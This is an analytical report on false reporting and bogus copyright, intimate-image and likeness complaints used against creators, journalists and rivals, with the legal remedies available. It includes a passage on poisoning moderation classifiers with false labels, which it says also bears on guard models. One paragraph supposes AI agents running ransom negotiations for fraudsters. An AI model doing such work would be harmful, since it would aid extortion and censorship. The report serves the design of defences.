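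Platforms could also consider how reporters relate to the target. Gazia and colleagues trained a model on the text and social connections of Twitter accounts, and it was 97% effective at identifying accounts previously blocked for harassment. A platform might use a similar model to discount reports from a target's known harassers. But the training data came from accounts that Kashmiri activists followed or blocked, and their opponents would have supplied very different labels.

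Platforms can also give more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. X does this in Community Notes, its system for adding context to posts, which publishes a note when raters with different outlooks find it helpful. Attackers can manipulate this system too. In simulations, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that coordinated raters making up about 20% of the total could suppress every helpful note they targeted while leaving other notes untouched. A sudden shortage of notes from one side could reveal the attack. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) puts the share of raters needed to suppress notes this way at 5 to 20% and cites evidence that well-placed accounts can fake agreement across party lines.

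### How attackers get round reputation systems

An attacker can build trust by rating honestly and exploit it later. Ghosh and colleagues point out that people who care about only one post have good reason to rate all the others accurately. Their method resists this as long as the colluders are few compared with the honest raters. But many posts attract only a handful of reports, and if ten of a post's twelve raters are colluding, they easily outnumber the honest ones.

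Zheleva and colleagues calculate the minimum time a user needs to become trusted. Starting from zero, a user who earns a reward every day reaches a trust threshold θ after log(1 − θ) / log(1 − α) days. With α at 0.1, that is 4 days for a threshold of 0.3 and 16 days for a threshold of 0.8, which is not long for a determined attacker. The attacker also needs enough accounts. If the system blocks a message once its reporters' combined trust exceeds 0.2% of the number of trusted users, then with 34,803 trusted users an attacker needs about 232 accounts with a trust of 0.3, or 70 with full trust.

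Attackers can gain trust as reporters faster by reporting their own spam before anyone else does, if the system rewards the earliest reporters. On a social platform, they could post obvious violations from throwaway accounts and report those. Zheleva and colleagues suggest rewarding a random selection of the early reporters instead. It would also make sense to keep separate records for each kind of accusation, since skill at spotting spam is weak evidence that someone can be trusted to accuse a journalist of hate speech.

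If new accounts start with no weight, a woman who joins a site to report a fake profile that uses her photographs will have no effect. Most honest users gain little more weight than that. In a sample of 2,715 reliable spam reporters, Zheleva and colleagues found that most were active on only a few days in a month. A reasonable compromise is to give each new reporter an average weight but limit the combined weight of new accounts' reports against any one post.

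Reputation scores can also drive away good reporters. *Cleaning Up the Streets* warns that a measure of accuracy that ignores users' own perspectives could alienate committed volunteers. It also found mixed support for giving some people's flags priority. Someone who reports difficult cases will be overruled more often than an equally honest person who reports only obvious spam.

Attackers who don't want to wait can buy or hijack accounts with a good history. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that limits on each account's activity have helped create busy black markets in accounts and internet addresses. A platform can give an account's reports less weight when its device and habits change together, though honest people also buy new phones and develop new interests.

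Special privileges make an account more valuable to steal. YouTube's Heroes programme, launched in 2016, gave selected users priority review and tools for reporting in bulk. European law now gives approved organisations a formal version of this status, which *There is literally zero funding* (2026) examines.

Weights can be wrong even without an attacker. In 2011 Facebook automatically disabled apps that received too much negative feedback. Vernal (2011) admitted in *Using Feedback to Shape Distribution* that a change to this system gave some kinds of feedback too much weight and wrongly disabled several apps. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, advises against letting user feedback directly trigger any penalty. Some of the Kashmiri activists whom Gazia and colleagues interviewed also asked for an end to automatic bans for accounts that many people report. A platform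 can still use the probability from Bayes' rule to decide which posts its reviewers see first.

The number of reports is an even poorer basis for suspending someone than for removing a post. On Yahoo Answers, only about half of the 1% of users with the most flags were suspended, partly because people who post a lot collect a lot of flags. Adjusting for how much each user posted raised the share suspended to about 64%. About 40% of suspended users had never received a flag.

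### False reports as training data

If a platform trains its detectors on user reports, a false report can do damage long after the platform has dealt with the post. *Security and Privacy*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, gives the example of users who manipulate an image model by reporting harmless pictures as violent. Bursztein describes at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Those attackers marked spam as "not spam" to get it past the filter, but false accusations can corrupt a detector in the same way.

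Small communities are the easiest to harm. In a hypothetical training set of ten million posts, 500 mention a minor religious sect, and 100 of those are violations. Attackers report 400 innocent posts about the sect, and the platform adds them to the set as violations. The share of posts about the sect that are labeled as violations rises from 20% to 56%, although the false labels make up only 0.004% of the data. The next detector trained on this data may then flag members of the sect even if nobody reports them, while its overall accuracy barely changes.

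Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving each additional example less weight. He also suggests running a new detector beside the old one on the same traffic to see what has changed. Before release, he would also test the new detector on a fixed "golden" set of examples that it must classify correctly. In the example, the golden set would reveal the problem only if it included legitimate posts about the sect.

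Training on reviewers' verdicts instead of raw reports removes many of the false labels. But reviewers make some mistakes, and the posts they see are still a biased sample because attackers choose which ones to report. A platform can correct for this bias by having reviewers label a random sample of unreported posts. The same care applies to the examples developers use to fine-tune guard models.

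Contaminated training data also undermines automated detectors, one of the main checks on false reports. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020), a study of Wikipedia, notes that automatic flags may be less vulnerable to strategic flagging than human ones. That advantage shrinks if the detector was trained on reports from the same people. If a platform then multiplies the odds once for the report and again for the detector's score, it counts one group's opinion twice.

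### Anonymous reporting

People who report abuse often have good reason to hide their names. In a survey for *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), 60 respondents stressed the need to protect flaggers, including by concealing their identity from the people whose posts they flag. Retaliation can be severe. One activist told Gazia and colleagues that a Twitter user with almost 100,000 followers had published the activist's personal information. If harassers could find out who had reported them, many victims would probably stop reporting.

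Anonymity protects false accusers just as well. If a shopkeeper can't see who reported her page, she can't show that the complaints all came from a rival's staff, and the staff risk very little by lying. In the same survey, 20 respondents stressed the need to stop malicious flagging, and some wanted platforms to check that each flag came from a human without a political agenda. Checking that a human sent the flag is useful, but requiring that they have no political agenda would go too far, since someone with an agenda may still be reporting a genuine threat.

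Much of the conflict disappears if the platform knows who is reporting and the target does not. The method of Ghosh and colleagues requires accounts that last long enough to build a record, but it does not require real names. A platform could therefore conceal the reporters while telling the shopkeeper how many reports it received, which rule they cited and whether the accounts seemed to be connected. Even this can expose a reporter. If only three people could see a post, its author may be able to work out who reported it just from learning that someone did.

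## False copyright claims against rivals and critics

Unlike with a user report, the target of a copyright notice usually sees the name the claimant gave, but the platform often doesn't know whether that name is real. A false notice is also more effective than a false report, because a platform that ignores it may lose its safe harbor.

### How a notice works

The procedure comes from section 512 of the American copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998. The EU's rules on notices and the newer laws on intimate images work differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes section 512 as a "grand bargain" between internet companies and the copyright industries, in which hosts don't have to search their services for infringing material as long as they act on owners' complaints. Under the damages rules in the U.S.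 Copyright Office's *Chapter 5*, an infringer owes the owner either the owner's actual losses and the infringer's profits, or statutory damages within a fixed range. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and very few users' videos are worth that risk to a host.

Suppose the gym's owner claims the customer's video as his own. The case would go like this:

1. The owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the video and gives his contact details. He states that he believes in good faith that nobody authorised the use.
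2. The platform removes the video, tells the customer and records a strike. To keep its safe harbor, it needs a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances", but the statute doesn't say how many notices make a repeat infringer. YouTube can close a channel after three copyright strikes in 90 days.
3. The customer may send a counter-notice, which the platform forwards to the owner. Unless the owner sues, the video comes back after 10 to 14 business days.

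Even when the takedown process works as Congress intended, a video that infringes no copyright stays offline for at least two weeks, long enough to cover the end of an election campaign or most of a shop's Christmas season.

A user who files a counter-notice also has to swear to more than the claimant does. In the wording that Digital Law Online reproduces, the claimant must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, but swears under penalty of perjury only to having authority to act for the owner of the right. The user must state under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the platform removed the video by mistake or misidentified it. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the counter-notice must also give the user's name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of an American federal court, even if the user lives abroad. A dissident in hiding would therefore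 have to give her address to whoever filed the complaint.

Loren (2014), a law review article on takedown abuse, calls the counter-notice a "porous" shield. The law professor Eric Goldman once sent a counter-notice over something he had uploaded to the document-sharing site Scribd because he was confident of his position. But he writes in *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026) that most people who understand the risks might sensibly accept a bogus removal.

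### Why the penalty for lying rarely deters

Section 512(f) penalizes a claimant only for knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a notice, so the victim has to prove what the claimant knew.

The leading case is *Lenz v. Universal*. Stephanie Lenz posted 29 seconds of her toddler dancing to a Prince song, and Universal sent YouTube a takedown notice. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that claimants must consider fair use before they send a notice. Fair use is the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying, such as for criticism or news. But the court held that a claimant who sincerely believes the use is unlawful is not liable, even if the belief is unreasonable.

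Channel 781, a group of citizen journalists, lost a case under this subjective test in 2026. The broadcaster WCAC had sent takedown notices after the group reused its footage. *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026), by the digital rights group EFF, argues that WCAC gave fair use only cursory thought and that there was evidence it objected to the political use of its footage. EFF plans to appeal. Some judges have been stricter with claimants. A 2024 ruling described in Loeb & Loeb's *Mishiyev v. UMG Recordings, Inc* (2024) cited an appeals court's view that failing to consider fair use is itself a misrepresentation, although the judge doubted that the videos were fair use.

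*Lenz* mostly protects careless or aggressive claimants who do own a copyright. It shouldn't help someone who invents the ownership, since that person can hardly have believed the claim. In practice, outright fraudsters are still safe because they can give a false name, write from another country and ignore the lawsuit. Goldman says the main way to win a 512(f) case is by default judgment, which a court grants when the defendant doesn't respond. The winner still has to collect the money.

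Suing is also expensive. In one case listed in the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive a Motion* (2026), the person who brought the claim owed the defence $91,000. Even answering notices can be expensive. Findings from a 2025 trial at the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York describe a woman who hired a lawyer to send a counter-notice, then had to hire one again when the same opponent filed against five more of her videos.

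The law has worked in a few cases, usually where the victim had money or the claimant was easy to find. Diebold, a voting machine maker, sent notices against students who had published its internal emails about flaws in the machines. It lost in court in 2004 and paid $125,000. The first court award of damages for a false notice came in *Automattic v. Steiner* in 2014, according to *Judge Awards Damages in False DMCA Takedown Case* (Esquenet and Bulger, 2015). Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, had sued over a notice against a student journalist's blog post. The award was about $25,000, most of it for legal fees, and the defendant never appeared in court.

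Alper Automotive won at trial and on appeal against Day to Day Imports, another seller of car accessories. Bungie, a games company, won a ruling in 2024 against a man who had posed as its employee, in a lawsuit few YouTubers could have afforded. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases* (2024) reports that he sent 96 takedown notices in Bungie's name to retaliate after it took down one of his YouTube videos.

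### Automated claims and backdated posts

Large rights holders usually rely on automated matching instead of writing notices one at a time. With YouTube's Content ID and Meta's Rights Manager, an approved owner registers reference copies of its works, and software looks for matches in other people's posts. Rights Manager lets the owner monitor, block or take action against a match, according to Bar and Bench's *Why are scammers getting Meta’s copyright protection tool but not creators?* Content ID offers similar choices and can also send the video's advertising income to the claimant.

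An ordinary Content ID claim doesn't bring a strike, so it is more useful for theft than for censorship. In 2023, a US court sentenced Jose Teran to nearly six years in prison for a scheme that used Content ID to collect more than $20 million in royalties on other people's music.

The software can establish that two videos match, but it can't tell who made them. If a thief registers a stolen video first, an accurate detector will find the creator's original and treat it as the copy. (Police officers have tried to exploit the same matching by playing pop songs while people filmed them.)

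In two lawsuits in India, Pushkar Raj Thakur, who teaches personal finance, and Neeraj Joshi, another creator, allege that people copied their Instagram videos into old Facebook posts, replacing the earlier content, so that the copies looked older than the originals. Facebook kept displaying the old post's date. According to Bar and Bench's *Facebook's edit function misused to backdate posts and claim copyright*, Thakur and Joshi allege that those people then used the posts to claim ownership through Rights Manager and bring strikes against the original videos. They also allege that Meta acted without properly examining the edit history or the real order of publication. If that is right, Meta probably had the evidence it needed, since both the Facebook post and the Instagram video were on its own services.

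Restricting who can use Rights Manager was supposed to prevent such abuse. Mohit Kumar, who teaches business and AI, told the Delhi High Court that he had applied for access three times without success, while scammers registered his videos as theirs. His lawyer said some people with only a few hundred followers seemed to have been given access. The court compared this to "giving the key to the robber and not to the owner of the house". Meta reversed the strikes against Kumar and agreed to reconsider his application.

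### Strikes for ransom

In September 2026 the BBC reported that scammers were filing false copyright complaints against Instagram creators and charging them to withdraw the complaints. The owner of Lost in Time History, an account with more than 1.5 million followers, said he had received dozens of obviously fake complaints that year. Some came repeatedly from the same email address. After Instagram temporarily took his account down, he paid one extortionist $50 in cryptocurrency because he expected an appeal to take longer.

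According to *Instagram creators hit by ransom demands* (Truță, 2026), more strikes followed almost immediately, and the creator eventually lost the ability to earn money from the account. The BBC also saw a demand for $900 to withdraw a single strike. Another creator said he lost brand contracts while waiting for Meta to resolve the problem.

Even small payments can make the scam profitable. Suppose each notice and message to the victim take five minutes, and two victims in a hundred pay $50. The scammer earns $100 for a little over eight hours' work, or about $12 an hour, and much more if software sends the notices or one victim pays $900. The victim weighs $50 against weeks of lost income. Victims who pay also show the scammer that they are worth attacking again.

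*Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment* (Bradbury, 2026) attributes the scam's success to Meta's automated processing. Only owners and their representatives may file a complaint, but Meta doesn't check the filer's identity before it acts. *Instagram creators hit by new fake copyright strike scam* (The News International, 2026) reports that creators complain the official appeal is slow unless they pay $9.99 a month for Meta Verified, which includes live support. Meta told the BBC that it had restored the affected content and "added additional protections" to the accounts. It didn't say what these protections were or announce similar ones for other users.

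All three articles rely on the BBC's interviews, so they don't confirm one another. The court cases in Delhi provide separate evidence. Saurabh Maurya, who posts as "IITian Trader", sued after Meta suspended his Instagram account. Meta's lawyer told the court that the company had found 13 copyright strikes against him to be fake, had reversed them and had restored the account.

Thakur got no protection until he went back to court. On 29 May a judge asked Meta what it was doing about the abuse, but a month later Thakur's lawyer said Meta was still removing his videos. The Delhi High Court's *Pushkar Raj Thakur v. John Doe/Ashok Kumar and Ors* (2026) records that on 1 July Meta promised not to remove any more of them over copyright strikes before the next hearing, and not to close his account over repeated strikes. Meta also agreed to restore the deleted videos once he supplied their URLs.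 Thakur is seeking about 20 million rupees in damages from Meta and the alleged infringers.

In Joshi's case, the court ordered Meta to hand over subscriber details and IP address logs within three weeks. These records could identify the people behind the claims, which an ordinary appeal to the platform would not do. Meta told the court on 9 September that it had restored two videos by the comedian Pulkit Mani, according to LiveLaw's *Delhi High Court Issues Summons On Stand-Up Comedian Pulkit Mani's Suit* (2026).

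The court's rulings could help more than individual creators. Bar and Bench's *Can social media platforms suspend accounts based on copyright strikes?* reports that in Maurya's case, Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani told Meta, Google and Telegram to address whether such suspensions violate two earlier Indian judgments on the duties of online platforms. He set the next hearing for 24 September. Another creator, Nitin Joshi, has filed a public interest petition in which he blames criminal syndicates for much of the extortion, according to Srivastava's *Delhi High Court Justice Tejas Karia recuses from hearing PIL*.

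Most victims will never sue. *False Copyright Strikes on Meta Platforms* (2026), by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, says several more creators have brought the same complaint to the group.

### The dog-book lawsuit

A complaint filed in a Florida federal court in autumn 2026 alleges a campaign of mass reporting and false notices. The plaintiff, The Everything Editions, sells $120 books of dog photographs under the name The Dog Book. It accuses Remus Collection, which sells dog books at the same price, of hiring someone to get its accounts banned. No court has tested the allegations, and the defendants had not yet appeared when Van der Sar described the case in *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire*.

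| Date in 2026 | What the complaint alleges |
|---|---|
| August | Remus accuses The Dog Book of infringing its copyrights, which The Dog Book disputes |
| Before 7 September | One of Remus's principals and others ask their Instagram followers to report The Dog Book for "scam/fraud" |
| 7 September | Instagram suspends The Dog Book's account, citing its rules on account integrity |
| 8 September | Remus's lawyer agrees in writing that Remus will stop calling The Dog Book a scam or fraud |
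| 9 September | Instagram disables the first replacement account after further reports |
| Early October | Meta receives six copyright notices against The Dog Book's posts, all naming "The dog book" as the owner, and acts on them |
| Mid-October | A man tells The Dog Book that he filed the notices and that a client is paying him $1,000 to get its Facebook and Instagram pages banned. He offers to withdraw the strikes if it takes the pages offline for 30 hours, so that he can collect his fee |
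| A weekend after that | The Dog Book takes its pages down. The man complains that they came back after 18 hours and cost him his payment, and threatens the Instagram account again |
| The weeks before the lawsuit | More than 400 reports accuse The Dog Book's Facebook accounts of showing sexually explicit content |
| Autumn | The Dog Book sues for misrepresentation, false advertising and defamation, among other things, and puts its losses at more than $600,000 |

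Most of the complaint's evidence that Remus hired the man comes from the man himself. He answered "Yes" when The Dog Book listed Remus and its principals and asked whether they were behind the takedowns, but the question was leading and he was trying to make a deal with both sides. He also forwarded messages about payment for a permanent ban, but a forwarded message doesn't prove who wrote it. Meta's records of who filed the notices and the man's payment records would be better evidence.

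Meta should have found the notices odd, since they named The Dog Book as both the owner of the pictures and the account that had copied them. But automatically rejecting such notices would be a mistake, because when an impostor copies a shop's name and photographs, the real owner's notice also carries the same name as the account being reported. Meta could have distinguished the two cases by emailing the account's registered address to ask whether the account holder had filed the complaint.

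The Dog Book may be the first victim to sue a seller of takedowns. Van der Sar believes its lawsuit is the first American one to target such a seller, but Meta had already sued Idriss Qibaa, accusing him of selling the ability to disable Instagram accounts, according to 404 Media.

### Silencing activists and journalists

The Stanford Internet Observatory studied a network of Twitter accounts that used false copyright claims against critics of Tanzania's government. The operators copied activists' tweets onto a website and gave the copies earlier dates. Then they complained to Twitter that the activists had copied them. Twitter removed the tweets and suspended two prominent activists, but restored the accounts once it learned of the scheme. The network supported the government, but the evidence doesn't show that the government ran it.

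The accounts had nine followers on average, and 166 had none, so a system designed to detect influential propaganda would have missed them. The forgery was crude. One page gave its publication time as 2:19 pm on 27 September, but its source code recorded the last change at 2:21 pm on 2 October. Somebody had evidently created the page on 2 October, changed only the date and saved it two minutes later. Anyone at Twitter who had looked at the code could have noticed this.

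More recent campaigns against journalists have used hired help. In the summer of 2026, YouTube removed the channel of Monitori, a Georgian news outlet, after copyright claims against three videos. The videos covered the luxury handbags of a politician's wife, judges under sanctions, and tax changes that benefited a businessman with government links. One claimant said that Monitori had copied his thumbnail design.

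OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026) describes how a Monitori reporter pretended to be a customer and wrote to the claimant's email address. The man who replied said he worked from India, charged $3,000 to $5,000 and didn't know who had ordered this job, because the request had come through another seller. "I terminated this channel," he told her. After she revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw the complaints for $380 a video. His account is much stronger evidence than a seller's advertisement, because YouTube had named his complaint in its email.

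YouTube restored the channel. Days after the YouTube removal, Facebook took down Monitori's page over another bogus claim, then restored it when the outlet objected. Radio Azattyq, the Kazakh service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, also temporarily lost its Instagram page. Reporters traced one of the complaints about its work, against a story on a presidential decree about elections, to a gamer in Pakistan.

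Alberto Fittarelli, who studies disinformation at Citizen Lab in Toronto, told OCCRP that people underestimate this kind of attack because other users can't see it. Anyone who opens a page can see a flood of abusive comments, but readers may not know that an article existed if a copyright claim has removed it.

### Machine-written complaints

There is little evidence so far that AI writes many of these complaints. Bradbury says only that AI "could" help scammers file them in bulk. The News International says that AI has already let criminals scale up the scam, but it attributes this to unnamed experts and gives no example. The Dog Book asked whether an AI tool had written Remus's website, but that question was about the original copyright dispute, not the six notices.

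Fraudsters have sent false copyright notices in large numbers without obvious help from AI. In 2023 Google sued two men in Vietnam, accusing them of using at least 65 accounts to send false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, many of them competitors' pages. Sending that many notices took persistence more than good writing, which makes no difference if a platform acts on any complete form.

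AI would become more useful to fraudsters if platforms started checking copyright claims. Fraudsters could use it to fill a backdated website with convincing articles, so that a stolen report appeared to belong to a real news outlet, or to argue at length with a reviewer. An AI agent could probably handle the ransom negotiations too. But signs of machine writing would be a poor test for fraud, because an honest photographer may also use a chatbot to draft a takedown notice.

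### Checks that spare honest claimants

Rights holders have good reasons to want fast removal. A pirated broadcast of a boxing match does most of its damage in one evening. A photographer who finds her picture in a shop's advertisement can't pay for a lawsuit over a $200 licence fee. Many of the people who face false claims need the same protection, as Kumar's applications for Rights Manager show.

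Maurya's lawyer suggested that only registered copyright owners, or people a court has declared owners, should be able to bring a strike. This would stop most of the frauds described here. But copyright exists without registration in India and the United States, so the rule would also shut out many ordinary creators.

Separating removal from punishment would burden honest owners less. Section 512 requires a platform to remove the item quickly but leaves more room for judgement about closing accounts. A platform could take the video down at once and hold back the strike until the user has had a week or so to answer. The owner would still get fast removal, but the attacker would not get the suspension, which is usually what the client is paying for. The delay would have to be short, because it would give some pirates extra time and because American courts have held that someone can be a repeat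 infringer without ever losing a lawsuit.

The platform should also count several notices from one new claimant as a single accusation until someone has checked at least one of them. Under that rule, three complaints from the same sender about three videos would bring one strike instead of three and would not close a channel. The platform would also have to look for links between claimants, since the complaints against Monitori came from three accounts.

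Platforms can check dates properly without burdening honest claimants. If a platform hosts both videos, it can compare their upload times and ignore the displayed dates. It should treat a date on an outside website as unverified, because whoever controls the site can change it. An earlier upload doesn't prove ownership, since a thief may leak a film before the studio releases it. A person should therefore review cases where the dates conflict.

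Thakur has asked the court to make Meta verify claimants' identities. If one new claimant in 50 is a fraudster and the check takes ten minutes, the 49 honest claimants together spend about eight hours for each fraudster checked. That seems reasonable, since each of them does it only once. Fraudsters can buy or forge documents, but doing so raises their costs, and a platform that catches one can cancel all of that person's claims at once.

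The law limits how far a platform can go in requiring senders to verify their identity. A complete notice triggers the duty to remove even if the sender hasn't shown identification, so a host that waits for it could lose its safe harbor. The statute doesn't require platforms to offer Rights Manager or Content ID, so they have much more freedom to require verified identity and proof of authorship for those tools. They could also require verification before issuing any strike.

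Withdrawn complaints can also be a sign of abuse. Someone who files complaints against thirty unrelated creators and then withdraws them one by one may be extorting money from the creators, or may be a photographer whose infringers are paying for licences. Asking the creators what happened would usually show which.

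## Fast-removal laws and their rules against abusive complaints

American copyright law requires a host to act quickly on a notice but sets no fixed deadline. The Take It Down Act, a US law on intimate images published without consent, gives platforms 48 hours to act. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets no fixed deadline for ordinary notices and requires platforms to stop processing notices from people who keep sending baseless ones.

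### How a deadline changes the choice

A platform that receives a complaint can go wrong by leaving up a real violation or by removing an innocent post. Let *F* be the average cost to the platform of the first mistake, *R* the cost of the second and *q* the chance that the complaint is genuine. Leaving the post up costs *qF* on average and removing it costs (1 − *q*)*R*, so removal is cheaper whenever

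*q* > *R* / (*F* + *R*)

The Take It Down Act exposes platforms to civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. No regulator will pursue every missed request, so suppose the chance of a penalty is 1%, which makes the expected penalty, *F*, about $531. Suppose also that wrongly removing a post costs the platform $50 in lost advertising and staff time. A platform that couldn't tell true requests from false ones would then save money by granting them all if more than 8.6% were true. If each wrongful removal cost it $500, perhaps because posters could claim compensation, that threshold would be 49%.

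When nine in ten requests are false, granting them all without review costs $45 per request, much more than having a moderator look at each one briefly. A brief look is also enough to reject a claim that the gym video is an intimate image. But nobody can tell from a nude photograph whether the person in it agreed to its publication, and a poster who has a signed release might not see the platform's message before the 48 hours run out. The deadline therefore mainly endangers lawful nudity and sexual material if someone checks every request, but it puts any post at risk if software grants requests without review.

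A penalty for false complaints would raise *c*, the attacker's cost in the earlier model, so fewer people would lie, but it wouldn't change this threshold. A short deadline without such a penalty raises the attacker's chance of success and leaves *c* close to zero.

### What the Take It Down Act requires

Congress passed the Act in April 2025 and the President signed it on 19 May. Its criminal ban on publishing such images took effect immediately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), while platforms had a year to prepare. The Act covers real images and "digital forgeries", fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones.

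The duties apply to services that are open to the public and mainly host users' content, and to sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. The definition reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Notice and Removal of Nonconsensual Intimate Visual Depictions* exempts email, broadband providers and sites where comments are incidental to the owner's own content.

Only the person shown in an image, or someone authorised to act for them, may request its removal. Under section 3 of the U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the request must be in writing and contain:

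- a physical or electronic signature
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information
- contact details

The list doesn't include proof of identity or an oath, whereas a copyright claimant must at least swear that they have authority to act for the owner. A stranger can therefore type somebody else's name and produce a request that looks complete. The request is invalid because it doesn't come from the person in the image, but the platform can't tell that from the form.

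After receiving a valid request, the platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

Section 3 protects platforms from "any claim" over a good-faith removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful. The law firm Latham & Watkins wrote that the Act encourages a "somewhat aggressive approach". But the protection applies only if the removal is based on facts that make unlawful publication apparent, so a court might not extend it to a platform that deleted a picture of a fully dressed politician without looking at it.

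Section 3 contains no penalty for a false request. It also doesn't require the platform to tell the poster about the removal, hear a reply or restore a lawful image, though platforms may choose to do so. Copyright law at least provides a counter-notice and a weak penalty for lying.

The duty to remove images also covers more than the crime does. Publishing an intimate image of an adult isn't a crime under the Act if the image is a matter of public concern, or if the person voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting. Section 3, which contains the removal duty, doesn't repeat these exceptions. Someone could legally post a photograph of prisoners stripped by their guards, and the platform might still have to remove it at a prisoner's request. An official who wanted it removed could send that request in the prisoner's name.

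### The first months of enforcement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the platforms' duties on 19 May 2026. It opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no process for receiving them, according to an FTC announcement (2026). Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline.

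The FTC also warned 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes and which seemed to offer victims no way to request removal. The letter said it did not reflect "a formal determination" that the recipient had broken the law. The agency has kept publicising the complaints site, and its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs victims there if a platform misses the 48-hour deadline. In October the FTC announced a December event for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). It does not appear to have announced a lawsuit or fine against any platform under the Act by early December.

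Criminal enforcement has gone further. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by NCOSE, a campaign group that lobbied for the law, reports a first conviction in April 2026 and the seizure of two websites that published sexual deepfakes. These cases show that the government is using the Act against publishers of abusive images, but they don't show how platforms handle removal requests.

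Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, checked the reporting forms of 16 platforms three times in the week before the deadline. It found some way to report fake intimate images on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some of the forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's required an account.

In its guidance for businesses, the FTC encourages platforms to accept requests from people without accounts, give each request a tracking number and tell the requester what happened. The guidance includes no advice on recognising false requests or informing the poster. The FTC also suggests that platforms use hash matching to block images they have already removed, and share the hashes with StopNCII.org for adults or the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for minors.

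Sharing hashes spares victims from having to report the same picture to many sites. But if a platform shares the hash of a lawful picture after a false request, several services could remove it at once. Platforms can reduce this risk by removing the picture first and sharing its hash only after a person has reviewed the request.

The Act doesn't require platforms to publish any figures, so it is hard to know how many requests are false. In Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, urged platforms to disclose how many requests they receive and reject, and how many removals they later reverse. She thought the end of 2026 was a reasonable date to do so.

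### The DSA's treatment of bad notices

Article 16 of the DSA lets anyone notify a host about content they consider illegal. The notice should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location and include a statement of good faith. It should also give the sender's name and email address, except in cases of child sexual abuse. The host must decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner".

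A notice counts as giving the host knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. This lowers *F* for doubtful claims, so the host has less reason to remove a post just to be safe.

The EU requires platforms to remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving an order from a national authority. Only such an order triggers the deadline, so a rival's complaint can't do so directly.

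Article 22 gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers". National regulators grant this status to organisations that have relevant expertise, are independent of the platforms and work accurately. The platform still decides whether to remove the content. If a trusted flagger sends many inaccurate notices, the platform must inform the regulator, which can investigate and withdraw the status. An attacker would gain more from trusted flagger status than from an ordinary account, but would find the status much harder to replace.

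Article 23 covers abuse by everyone else. If someone frequently sends manifestly unfounded notices, the platform must warn them and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. It must consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of all the person's notices, the seriousness of the abuse and, where possible, the person's intent. Someone who sends 40 notices, 38 of them plainly baseless, should therefore face suspension, but a charity that gets 38 wrong out of 4,000 should not.

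Platforms must publish how often they suspend people for misuse, as the European Commission explains. The first reports in a standard format were due in February 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. A dashboard by Kieran Maynard compares the reports of 33 services, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, for the second half of 2025.

A platform may report few suspensions even when abuse is common, because attackers can easily stay outside Article 23. If forty people each send one false notice, none of them meets the article's requirement of frequent abuse, and one person with forty email addresses can look the same. The article also requires notices to be manifestly unfounded, and a claim backed by a well-forged document isn't. It covers notices about illegal content, whereas mass-reporting groups mostly accuse their targets of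 breaking the platform's own rules. Platforms may also be suspending some of these people under their spam policies and counting those suspensions elsewhere.

| | Take It Down Act | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | The person shown, or someone authorised to act for them | Anyone |
| Subject | Intimate images published without consent | Any illegal content |
| Deadline | 48 hours | No fixed number of hours |
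| Rights of the poster | None in section 3 | Reasons for the decision and a way to challenge it |
| False complaints | No penalty in section 3 | Suspension for frequent, manifestly unfounded notices |

Platforms don't always meet the DSA's procedural duties. One part of Article 16 requires them to promptly tell people who send notices what they decided and how to challenge the decision. The consultancy KPMG compared the audit reports that the largest platforms must commission and found that 43% contained a negative opinion on this duty.

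### Complaints about likeness

In a likeness complaint, a person objects that a post uses their face or voice, usually in a deepfake. Unlike copyright complaints, these let attackers target footage they have no rights in. For example, a councillor filmed taking a bribe can claim that AI generated the video.

Indicator found that YouTube accepts complaints about AI deepfakes through its privacy process and has a separate form for the Take It Down Act. TikTok's online form covers explicit deepfakes whether or not the person is thought to have consented. TikTok therefore avoids having to judge consent, which is difficult, but it still has to decide whether the video is fake. The Take It Down Act covers both real and fake images, so disputes under it are usually about consent.

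Identity checks stop impostors. When YouTube opened its likeness-detection tool to creators in October 2025, it required a government ID and a short video of the user's face. But the councillor would pass this check, since he really is the man in the footage. The poster can refute his claim, for example with the original file or a longer recording. The platform should therefore ask the poster for evidence before removing the video, unless it is intimate or part of a scam.

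### Speed and safeguards

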